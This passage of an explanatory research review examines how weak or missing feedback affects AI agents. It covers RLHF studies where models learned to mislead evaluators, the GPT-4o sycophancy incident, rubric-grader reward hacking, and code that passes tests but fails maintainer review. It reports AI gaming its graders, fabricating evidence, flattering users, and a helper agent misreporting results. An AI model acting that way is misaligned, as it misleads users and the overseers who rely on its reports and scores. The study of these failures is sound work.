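Zhu and colleagues also found a way for agents to improve without being told the right answers. Two models each attempted a task twice. A third model compared the four attempts and proposed lessons, and the first two models had to approve each lesson before it was stored. The models could see the rules of the task and how the tools responded, but not whether an attempt had succeeded. A single model then used the stored lessons on new customer-service tasks.

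| How the agents made the notes | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| No notes | 76.4% |
| One attempt, with the agent reflecting on its own work | 76.5% |
| One attempt, using ReasoningBank | 77.9% |
| Four attempts by the same model, compared with one another | 81.1% |
| Four attempts by two models, with lessons compared and reviewed | 85.1% |

An agent that simply reflected on its own work gained almost nothing, much like the agents that learned only from failures. Comparing attempts raised scores by up to nearly nine points. The reviewers here could examine the rules, the tool responses and four different attempts, whereas the models that together failed to correct Haiku's grades had only their own knowledge.

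Using different models seems to have mattered less than having this evidence. In a separate test on shop tasks the agents had already seen, the mixed team reached 88.6 percent, teams with one model in every role reached 86.6 to 87.1 percent, and an agent without notes reached 82.2 percent.

An agent can compare attempts only if it can safely repeat the task, as it can with a simulated customer, and a lot of professional work doesn't allow that.

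## What happens when the graders cannot see the mistakes?

When an agent can neither repeat a task nor check the result, developers have to rely on people or other language models to grade its work. This ought to be safer than letting the agent grade itself, since agents that do so accept many of their own mistakes. But a grader who can't see a mistake rewards it like good work, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat it.

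This goes a step beyond what happens to people. A doctor who never hears about a wrong diagnosis has no reason to change, but nothing pushes her toward the kinds of mistake that nobody notices. Training on approval can push a model that way. Suppose graders approve every right answer and some of the wrong ones:

approval rate = accuracy + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers that graders approve

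A model that is right 60 percent of the time and gets 40 percent of its wrong answers past the graders has an approval rate of 76 percent. If a more assured style lowers its accuracy to 55 percent but gets 70 percent of its wrong answers approved, its approval rate rises to 86.5 percent, so training will favor the assured style although it is less accurate. If the graders caught every mistake, approval would equal accuracy and training would favor the plainer style.

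### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the model to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches models to be right or only to seem right.

The researchers trained two models, both small for the time. One read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. They then paid 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. They paid more for correct judgments. For the story questions, they tried two sources of ratings: judgments of arguments about these stories, and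 general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

| Task and source of ratings | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Evaluators' overall error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
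| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', so they were not being lazy. On the story questions, both the trained and untrained models made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing and its arguments contradicted themselves less often.

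The programming result is the clearest example of a model learning to exploit a gap in its grading. Wen and colleagues had noticed that students usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so during training they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Afterwards, the model wrote incorrect programs that passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests. Its programs were also harder to read, which made the evaluators rely even more on their tests. When the researchers rewarded models for correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often.

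These results now look less secure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the story experiment from the original code. They found that the code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answers to about 86 to 88 percent of the questions, and that the program that scored its answers received none of the story. In their rerun, the model answered about 98 percent of the questions with the same letter.

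They then gave both programs the full story, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had originally stayed at around 50. When they kept the newer model but withheld text again, it learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. So the missing text explains why the model failed to learn, but the other changes matter too.

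The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, but their paper doesn't mention this. Chandna and colleagues reran only the Chatbot Arena version of the tests, without human evaluators. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products.

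I would therefore not rely on the size of the effect Wen and colleagues reported, but the dispute fits the argument about feedback quite well. A grader who cannot see the story can only reward an argument for sounding good. When the grader could see the story, training on the same kind of ratings made the model more accurate.

### An update that users liked

The best-known case in a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

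OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to the combined effect of several changes in the update. Each had looked beneficial on its own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

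OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The new version generally did well on standard tests, and a small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had built a test for excessive agreement. OpenAI relied on the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

Thumbs-up ratings are prompt, plentiful and clear, but a user who asks whether to quit her job usually rates the answer before she has quit, so her rating reflects how the advice felt. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help, although a satisfied user may still have received bad advice.

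The evidence is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company published no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. People noticed the problem within days because the flattery was obvious to many of ChatGPT's users. A model that had learned to make subtle errors more convincing might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Turning judgment into a rubric

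Developers can have graders score an answer against a rubric instead of asking whether they like it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a question with a checkable answer as the simplest case, where the rubric has one criterion that software can verify. For open-ended questions, each prompt gets its own rubric, with criteria weighted by importance.

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can use ibuprofen for a headache. An invented rubric might look like this:

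| Criterion | Weight | One model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | Meets it |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 3 | Doesn't meet it |
| Tells her to check with a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Meets it |
| Tells her to go ahead and take ibuprofen | −5 | Avoids it |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an answer earns the weight of every good feature it has and every bad feature it avoids. The reward is that total divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. This answer scores (5 + 2 + 5) / 15, or 0.8.

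The rubric states the expert's priorities where anyone can inspect them. Grading can still go wrong in two ways. The grader may misapply a criterion, for example by accepting an answer that lists bleeding among ibuprofen's side effects but never mentions warfarin. Or the rubric may leave something out. An answer that warned about bleeding and then added, falsely, that taking the pill with food removes the risk would lose no points, because no criterion covers that claim.

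### Whether models learn the rubric or its purpose

Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems. They trained a model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak grader or a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they had three leading models check whether the answers met the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

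| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical and science | 83% and 76% | 92% and 92% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned. The weak grader's scores didn't show this, because they kept rising almost to the last step. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training stopped.

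The two graders made the same kinds of error, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Both gave credit, as a hurried human examiner might, when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

Using a better grader fixed much of this but not the flaws in the rubric. Judges using the rubric still preferred the model trained with the strong grader, while judges asked only which answer was better preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less relevant and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most criteria reward an answer for including something, though their evidence for this is only correlational.

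*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with other models. GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much to run, graded a separate set every 20 steps. On medical questions, both scores rose at first, so the model was probably improving. Around step 240, Sonnet's score peaked at 31 percent and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak.

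Yang and colleagues blame fixed criteria, many of which recur across rubrics. If every rubric includes "well-organized", a model can earn those points by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. They tried ignoring a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always work. On the science questions, this reduced the fall from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18, so most of it remained.

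Both studies rely on stronger models to determine what counts as a good answer, and those models could share a weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that a judge with a fixed bias would not produce one falling and one rising curve, although a judge whose errors changed along with the answers might. The two teams are also not independent. Both include people at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, and one researcher worked on both studies. Both teams trained small models, so the figures may not carry over to the largest systems. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a cleaner test, in which researchers plant known biases in a grader and check whether the model being trained finds them.

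Rubrics can still help. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes work in which training with both checkable answers and rubrics did better than training with either alone. In each run by Yang and colleagues, the model also learned a good deal from an imperfect rubric before it started to exploit it.

### Making experts' knowledge explicit

If the rubric is the weak point, developers could get better criteria from experts. Goldfarb and colleagues propose doing this by turning expertise into explicit procedures, where they think it becomes most reliable. They accept that simple formulas often beat professionals, and they see this as a reason for their approach.

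Their team spent several hundred hours interviewing senior practitioners about real AI answers, using techniques adapted from Klein's work on how experts notice cues. They wrote standards based on the interviews, and other experts used these to label answers. The team then adjusted an AI grader until it reproduced the labels.

They tested the method on how AI models report the news:

- Two experts who had not written the standards agreed well on what type of source each citation was, with a score of 0.83 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On whether an answer was neutral they scored 0.72.
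- On which way a biased answer leaned politically they scored 0.65, just short of the team's own minimum of 0.67.
- The AI grader's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad was 0.79 on a similar scale. Two AI coding agents that wrote their own grading schemes reached 0.30 and 0.03, but nobody had shown them any of the experts' labels.

Goldberg's statistical copies of clinicians support part of the argument, since they beat the clinicians by being more consistent. But consistency cannot correct how a judge weights the cues, which is what missing feedback mainly harms. If the judge in the earlier example had a weighting of 0.3 instead of 0.8, perfect consistency would raise her accuracy only from 0.135 to 0.18, and the procedure would apply her mistaken weights to every case.

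The proposal therefore depends on whether the experts learned the right cues. Goldfarb and colleagues think experts may have learned them for important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning, but Shanteau, whom they cite, put intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers. Goldfarb and colleagues don't discuss this conflict.

They could reasonably reply that they say only that some tasks "may" qualify, while Shanteau rated whole occupations, and people in most professions are good at some tasks and bad at others. He also listed photo interpreters among the real experts, and interpreting photographs is a large part of some intelligence work. An analyst might reliably identify a missile launcher in a satellite image but be unable to predict a coup. Similarly, a lawyer who drafts contracts may find out which clauses fail in court, but a judge never learns what a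 jailed defendant would have done if released.

Showing which tasks qualify would require comparing the experts' judgments with outcomes. Goldfarb and colleagues have not done this for intelligence or law, and their news test measures agreement among experts. They planned to grade sources, neutrality and factual accuracy but have not yet reported on accuracy, where the facts could most easily prove the experts wrong. They acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that another panel might set different standards. All five work for Forum AI, the company developing the method.

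They take one precaution against the gaming that rubric training produces. They publish their standards but keep the test questions secret, so developers cannot train models on the questions.

### Whether users notice an assistant that is always wrong

Once a model is in use, its users are its last graders. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an assistant keeps giving them wrong answers.

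Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, the assistant was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

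The table shows how often participants switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question they were sure about, and right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
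| 3: question they were sure about, and right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. The third experiment is the strongest test because the researchers randomly assigned people to the feedback conditions, and the assistant always argued for a false answer to a question the participant had answered correctly and confidently.

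Feedback helped a great deal but did not fully correct people's trust. In the first experiment, participants who had just watched the assistant get four answers wrong rated it unreliable but still took its advice 61 percent of the time. Chance would have produced about 40 percent, since they had little confidence in their own answers.

The participants without feedback resisted some of the false arguments. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on one of the first four questions, they switched to its answer 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But this did not make them more suspicious on the last question. Earlier studies had found that people can sometimes identify a bad adviser without feedback. An adviser who dates the US Constitution to 1450, for example, is easy to recognize as unreliable. Jones and colleagues suggest that an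 assistant making a fluent case for one of two plausible answers gives fewer such clues.

In a fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, participants sided with the AI in 83 percent of conversations and with a human adviser in 65 percent, and the gap was there from the first question. Trust in the AI started high and fell when people saw it make mistakes. If the same is true of ordinary users, good ratings from people who never learn the outcome are weak evidence that a model's advice is right.

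Flattery may make this worse. Across the experiments, an assistant that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to win the argument, even after the researchers controlled for how much the participant disagreed at the start. They did not vary flattery at random, so they can't say it caused the agreement.

The first three experiments used students at one American university, who had only five short conversations each and no reward for correct answers. The assistant was also told to argue its side, whereas a real assistant's errors are mostly accidental. People who use one assistant for months, with money or health at stake, may judge it better than the participants did, but they would still need some way to find out when it had been wrong.

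## Are AI agents weaker, or less aware of their errors, where answers cannot be checked?

Graders and users miss mistakes they cannot check for. If these gaps in feedback hold agents back as much as they seem to hold people back, agents should be less skilled and more overconfident in kinds of work where mistakes rarely come to light. Agents do fall short on work that software can't score, but missing feedback is only one possible reason, and there is less evidence on their overconfidence than on their skill.

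### Code that passes its tests

Programming allows an unusually close comparison, because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same code. For *Research Update* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task had taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR ran those programmers' tests, which the agent had not seen. Its staff then read a sample of the agent's work and judged whether the project could adopt it as it stood.

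The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time. METR reviewed 15 submissions, four of which had passed, and found none ready to use.

| Problem found in review | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
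| Other problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a submission that had passed, which is a third of the time the original programmers spent on the whole task.

The tests measure little beyond the first row, and the other problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. Only four submissions passed, which is a very small sample, but they suggest that the agent could often write working code without being able to do the rest of the job. METR's suggested explanation, which is close to the verifier's law, is that developers train models on rewards that software can calculate, so models should do best on what software can check. The formatting errors don't fit this explanation well, because software can easily check formatting and the agent still got it wrong about three times in four.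 An agent's performance may therefore depend less on what a verifier could check than on what developers, or the agent itself, did check.

METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing who had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they would have accepted only 68 percent of those.

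Across the five models, about 56 percent of the attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have accepted only about 21 percent. Adjusting for how strictly they judged human work raises the acceptance rate to a little over 30 percent, so about half of the AI code that passes its tests would still fail review. Some of these rejections were for style, but in others the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

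OpenAI points out that tests can also reject correct solutions, because programmers write a project's tests to confirm one specific change and a correct solution may work differently. METR checked for this by having maintainers review 31 AI changes that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of 27 tasks, so this does not seem to have affected METR's comparison much.

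METR does not claim that the models could not pass review. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. The human changes in the comparison had already been through that process, so some of the gap may come from the lack of feedback during the task rather than from gaps in the models' training.

The models were also old by 2026 standards. FrontierCode is a newer test with a similar aim. According to Hyrax (2026), a company blog, the AI company Cognition asked more than 20 maintainers to turn their standards into explicit criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent on the hardest tasks. Those tasks are meant to be hard, so we can't tell from the score whether the gap between tests and review has grown or shrunk since METR's study.

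### Two research projects that the experts rejected

Some research work gives immediate feedback, and some gives almost none. An engineer knows at once when a program crashes, but a researcher may spend months on a question before finding out that it was a poor one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both kinds of work in the same project.

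The research questions were the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how a language model's different "personas" are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a prediction model usually receives. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments, and web access. It had to write a paper, which researchers from the original study then graded as conference reviewers would.

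The agents did all the engineering. They set up and repaired rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments, and produced finished documents. The original authors praised the literature reviews and said that the agents' opening ideas resembled their own early ones. But they gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and objected to the choice of data, the reasoning and the writing.

The agents tested their first ideas on small or hand-picked sets of data, got poor results, and dropped them for safer and less interesting ones. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried and abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours still left, and then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, the researcher who graded that paper, called that argument "a huge leap".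 Both agents used less than half of their model budget.

A feedback account would predict this split between engineering and judgment, and differences between projects can't explain it because both kinds of work were part of one project. But the agents had ample feedback while they worked, since each could send its draft to a copy of the model acting as a referee and to outside AI reviewing tools. The referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts, for example that one agent's data were "hand-picked". The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach.

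The agents' immediate problem was therefore that they used criticism poorly, partly because the reviews listed serious objections alongside many minor ones and the agents treated them as about equally important. Researchers learn which objections are fatal partly by seeing what happens to papers over the years. A model trained mostly on tasks that are scored quickly may have had little chance to learn this, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test that explanation. They disagree about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgment or getting stuck on an idea.

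The grades warrant caution because the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. The evaluation covered only two projects. In a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the agent found a more realistic dataset but again ran experiments too small to settle the question. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days. The team plans to repeat the exercise with newer models.

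### A contest in which everything had a score

A program can score data science work by comparing predictions with the right answers, so agents should do well at it if they are weak only where software cannot score the work. *AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-day contest with 17 data science problems, including predicting insurance fraud and deciding which patients were ready to leave the hospital. Twenty-nine teams competed and could use any AI tools. The researchers then ran AI systems on the same problems without human help.

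They scored each entry by the share of entrants it matched or beat, using this formula, where *n* is the number of entrants on a problem and *r* is the entry's rank:

score = (n + 1 − r) / n

An entry that came third of 20 would score 0.9. Anyone who skipped a problem got zero for it.

| Entrant | Average score | Rank among the 29 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best team of people using AI | 0.860 | 1st |
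| MorphMind, the best AI system working alone | 0.510 | 9th |
| Claude Code, working alone | 0.458 | 10th |
| GPT-5.5, asked once for a complete solution | 0.415 | 11th |
| Median team | 0.156 | |

The AI systems did better than most teams, though the median is low partly because skipped problems scored zero. They still fell well short of the best teams, in work where software could check every answer.

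The teams' reports suggest that people diagnosed the models' failures. Several strong teams worked out why a model was failing, for instance because the practice data differed from the test data, and then told the AI system what to change. In the healthcare problems, participants compared patients' vital signs with the ranges that doctors consider normal. Those ranges are in any medical textbook, so the AI systems had probably read them but failed to use them. Some people also chose a model with a slightly lower practice score because they suspected that the higher-scoring one had fitted quirks of the practice data. An agent that simply pursued the best score would have chosen the higher-scoring model.

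These findings come from what participants wrote about their own work, so they don't measure how much each human contribution was worth. The contest was also uneven, because the agents had ten minutes per problem, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per problem. Luo and colleagues designed the problems so that standard methods, which AI systems tend to choose, would do badly. They conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but every team was free to use AI, so the contest had no group of people working without it.

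On feedback, AgentDS mostly shows that checkable answers aren't enough for agents to do well. Software could score these problems, but nothing suggests that the models had practiced on similar ones, and ten minutes gave them little time to learn from the scores.

### Other reasons for the gap

Work that cannot be checked tends to take longer than work that can, it tends to leave more decisions open, and reviewers tend to disagree about it more. Any of these differences could lower an agent's score even if it had been trained with perfect feedback.

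Task length probably does not explain METR's first result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on other, automatically scored tasks that took people about an hour. Its score of 38 percent on METR's tasks, which averaged 1.3 hours, is similar, so these programs were not unusually hard to write. METR also read the instructions for every task and judged them clear enough for an agent to follow. Length and vagueness are much harder to rule out for the two research projects, which were chosen because they were open-ended.

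Agents can also look weaker under human review because reviewers usually demand several things at once. Suppose an agent meets each of five requirements 80 percent of the time, and success on one is unrelated to success on the others. A test that checks only one requirement will pass 80 percent of its work, while a reviewer who insists on all five will pass about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This gap appears even though the agent is equally good at the things software can check and the things it can't. Multiple requirements cannot be the whole explanation for METR's result, because its agent had so many separate faults, but they could account for much of the difference between test scores and verdicts on finished work.

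Reviewers are also inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's second study rejected about a third of the human changes that their projects had accepted. Comparing the AI results with this rejection rate corrects for general strictness, but it assumes that reviewers are as strict about the kinds of flaws AI systems produce as about the kinds people produce.

Finally, agents sometimes fail to improve even with clear feedback. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by researchers at Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress, in which leading models played a complex board game, kept notes on what they had learned, and were no better after 30 attempts. Every game ends with a known result, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain why the models failed to improve.

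### Whether skill carries over

Karpathy was not confident that skill would spread from checkable to uncheckable work. METR's second study allows a rough estimate of how much it had spread in programming. Its counts and the models' release dates imply that the share of AI changes passing the tests rose by about 28 percentage points a year. The share that maintainers would accept, adjusted for their strictness, rose by about 18 points a year, or about two-thirds as fast.

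That looks like substantial transfer, but most of it probably isn't. METR counted every change that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject, so the approval rate had to rise as more code worked. If maintainers had simply gone on accepting the same share of the code that passed, approval would have risen by about 16 points a year anyway. Only the other two or so points could reflect better work beyond passing tests, and the uncertainty is much larger than that. (The standard error on the difference between the two trends is 5.5 points, and when METR looked only at models that led the field on release, it could not distinguish the trends at all.)

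The reasons for rejection are more encouraging. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly moved, but many more changes passed the tests and were rejected only for code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. Agents were getting better at things the tests didn't measure, though METR cannot say whether this came from practice on checkable problems or from graders who rewarded tidy code.

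GPT-5's results suggest that the second is at least possible. It passed the tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, compared with 60 for Opus 4 and 63 for Sonnet 4.5, yet the maintainers found its code quality substantially worse. Something other than the skill that tests measure must therefore affect the quality that reviewers see.

Results are also mixed on SlopCodeBench, which tests agents as they keep adding to their own earlier code. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the share of stages at which the code passed its core tests rose from 35.5 to 53.8 percent, and the code's "erosion" score fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.442. But its verbosity score rose from 0.909 to 0.965. All three measures moved in the same directions from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex.

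Training on one kind of problem can even worsen performance on others. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* cites a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues, who compared retraining a whole neural network for a task with retraining only its last layer. Full retraining was about 2 percent more accurate on cases like those in the training data and about 7 percent less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Today's language models and training methods are very different, but the result shows that improvement on a practiced task does not guarantee improvement on related ones.

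None of this evidence isolates transfer, because none of the researchers controlled the language models' training. To isolate it, they would have to train copies of one model only on checkable problems, for different lengths of time, and have experts judge each copy's uncheckable work without knowing which copy produced it.

### Skill with hidden edges

The uneven results resemble the fractionated expertise of human professionals. Kirgis and colleagues also cite their own earlier experiment, in which a similar agent with an older model built and released an iPhone app without help. An agent shows a rather extreme form of this unevenness if it can ship an app, run a week of experiments and debug a cluster of machines, but then draws a sweeping conclusion from a handful of failed tests.

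The boundary seems to be as hard to see with agents as it is with people. Before running the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators who work on AI to predict what would happen. (One skipped some of the questions.)

| Prediction | How many expected it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would not | 10 of 12 | It did |
| The agent will get stuck in errors it can't resolve | 9 of 11 | It solved all but one, a fault in the software running it |
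| The agent will cherry-pick results or bend its statistics | 7 of 11 | The team found no significant cheating of this kind |
| The final paper will have obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 | Both papers broke the page limit |

These people knew the field well but misjudged the limits of the agents' skill in two cases out of four. They underestimated the agents' engineering and expected more dishonesty than they found. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the data didn't support them. In five instances, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent, which had instructions to check, caught it each time.

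When a person's skills are uneven, observers can often guess where they are strong and weak. Someone who can run a complicated experiment has usually spent years around experiments and picked up some sense of which ones are worth running. Agents did not learn that way, so good engineering is weaker evidence of good judgment in an agent than in a person. A manager who gives an agent a research project because it writes good code could easily overestimate its judgment.

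### Do agents know when they are wrong?

Research on human expertise predicts that confidence will exceed accuracy most in fields where answers go unchecked, but the gap is also hardest to measure there. Researchers need to know how often the answers were right, so they must wait for outcomes or trust experts, whose own judgment may be poor.

The two research projects offer a partial answer. The agents' own referee mostly gave the papers a "weak reject", while the human experts gave a "reject" and a "strong reject". The agents judged their work too leniently but did not think it was good, and at their original deadline they reported that their papers were not up to standard. Human professionals with poor feedback usually seem more satisfied with their work. Unlike most professionals, the agents also had a dedicated critic and a strong instruction to use it.

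The agents handled conflicting opinions less sensibly. One outside reviewing tool was much more generous than the others and recommended accepting some early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The referee's severity is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because both papers deserved rejection and a referee that rejected every paper would have done just as well.

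Kirgis and colleagues report that in their own tests on standard benchmarks, where answers can be checked, leading models remained poor at telling their successes from their failures, even as their accuracy improved. The database agent's grades likewise barely separated its right queries from its wrong ones. Poor self-knowledge is therefore not confined to areas where feedback is scarce, and the human pattern, in which calibration depends on feedback, may not hold for models.

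The way developers score models may help explain this. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, because a right answer earns 1 point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly, always answering will earn it 70 points on average, with 30 confident errors. Admitting ignorance on the other 40 will earn it 60 points with no errors, so training for the higher score teaches it to present guesses as if it knew the answers.

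If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1 point, the bluffing model in the example would score 70 − 30 = 40, and the honest one would still score 60. With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

On this account, even prompt, clear and plentiful feedback can produce overconfidence if it doesn't depend on how sure the learner was. Weather forecasters, by contrast, get feedback on the probabilities they state. The important difference between them and a language model may be what the feedback measures, not how much they get.

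A model that always sounds sure could also produce the predicted pattern, even if missing feedback had no effect on its confidence. Suppose a model claims to be 90 percent sure of everything but is right 85 percent of the time in mathematics and 50 percent of the time in business strategy. It would be overconfident by 5 points in mathematics and by 40 in strategy. Researchers who compared only these two gaps would wrongly conclude that poor feedback had made the model more confident about strategy.

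### Reading a model's confidence from the inside

Kahneman and Klein say that people have no inner marker that separates sound intuitions from unsound ones. Language models might have one, since a researcher can read the probability a model assigned to each word it wrote. But those probabilities mostly reflect how predictable the wording is, so a false sentence in a familiar style can contain very probable words, just as a coherent story makes a person feel sure.

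Researchers can adjust the probabilities to fit reality. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores for the possible answers by a number *T* before turning them into probabilities. If a model gives two possible answers scores of 4 and 0, the probability of the first is:

p = e^(4/T) / (e^(4/T) + 1)

The model's confidence is 98 percent with *T* = 1, 88 percent with *T* = 2, and 73 percent with *T* = 4. To choose *T*, researchers need questions with known answers, so that they can find the value at which, for example, answers given with 88 percent confidence are right about 88 percent of the time.

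Like human experience, this repair depends on feedback, and it works only if later questions resemble the ones used to set *T*. Someone who tuned *T* on exam questions would have no reason to trust it for legal strategy. Temperature scaling also leaves a model's answers to such two-way questions in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't make the wrong ones any easier to pick out. An inner signal may still be useful, but someone has to learn what it means from cases where the right answer became known.

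### Experts who stray outside their field

*Transitive Expert Error*, a January 2026 paper by Forest Mars, is about confidence that stays high while accuracy falls. Mars argues that skill in one field can make experts worse than beginners in a neighboring field that looks similar but works differently. His main example is the physicists and mathematicians who built financial models before the 2008 crisis. Much of the mathematics was the same, but traders, unlike atoms, change their behavior when someone publishes a theory about them. Mars thinks such errors are worst when the two fields share a vocabulary, when people want an immediate answer, and when feedback is slow.

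Mars then applies this to AI systems that send each input to one of several specialized parts. In his example, someone asks how "the net" handles sudden increases in "load". The question is about fishing, but the words suggest computers, so the system sends it to the part specialized in computer networks, which produces a fluent but irrelevant answer. In another version, no suitable part exists and the system must pick one anyway. He expects the errors to be confident, well written and concentrated at the borders between fields.

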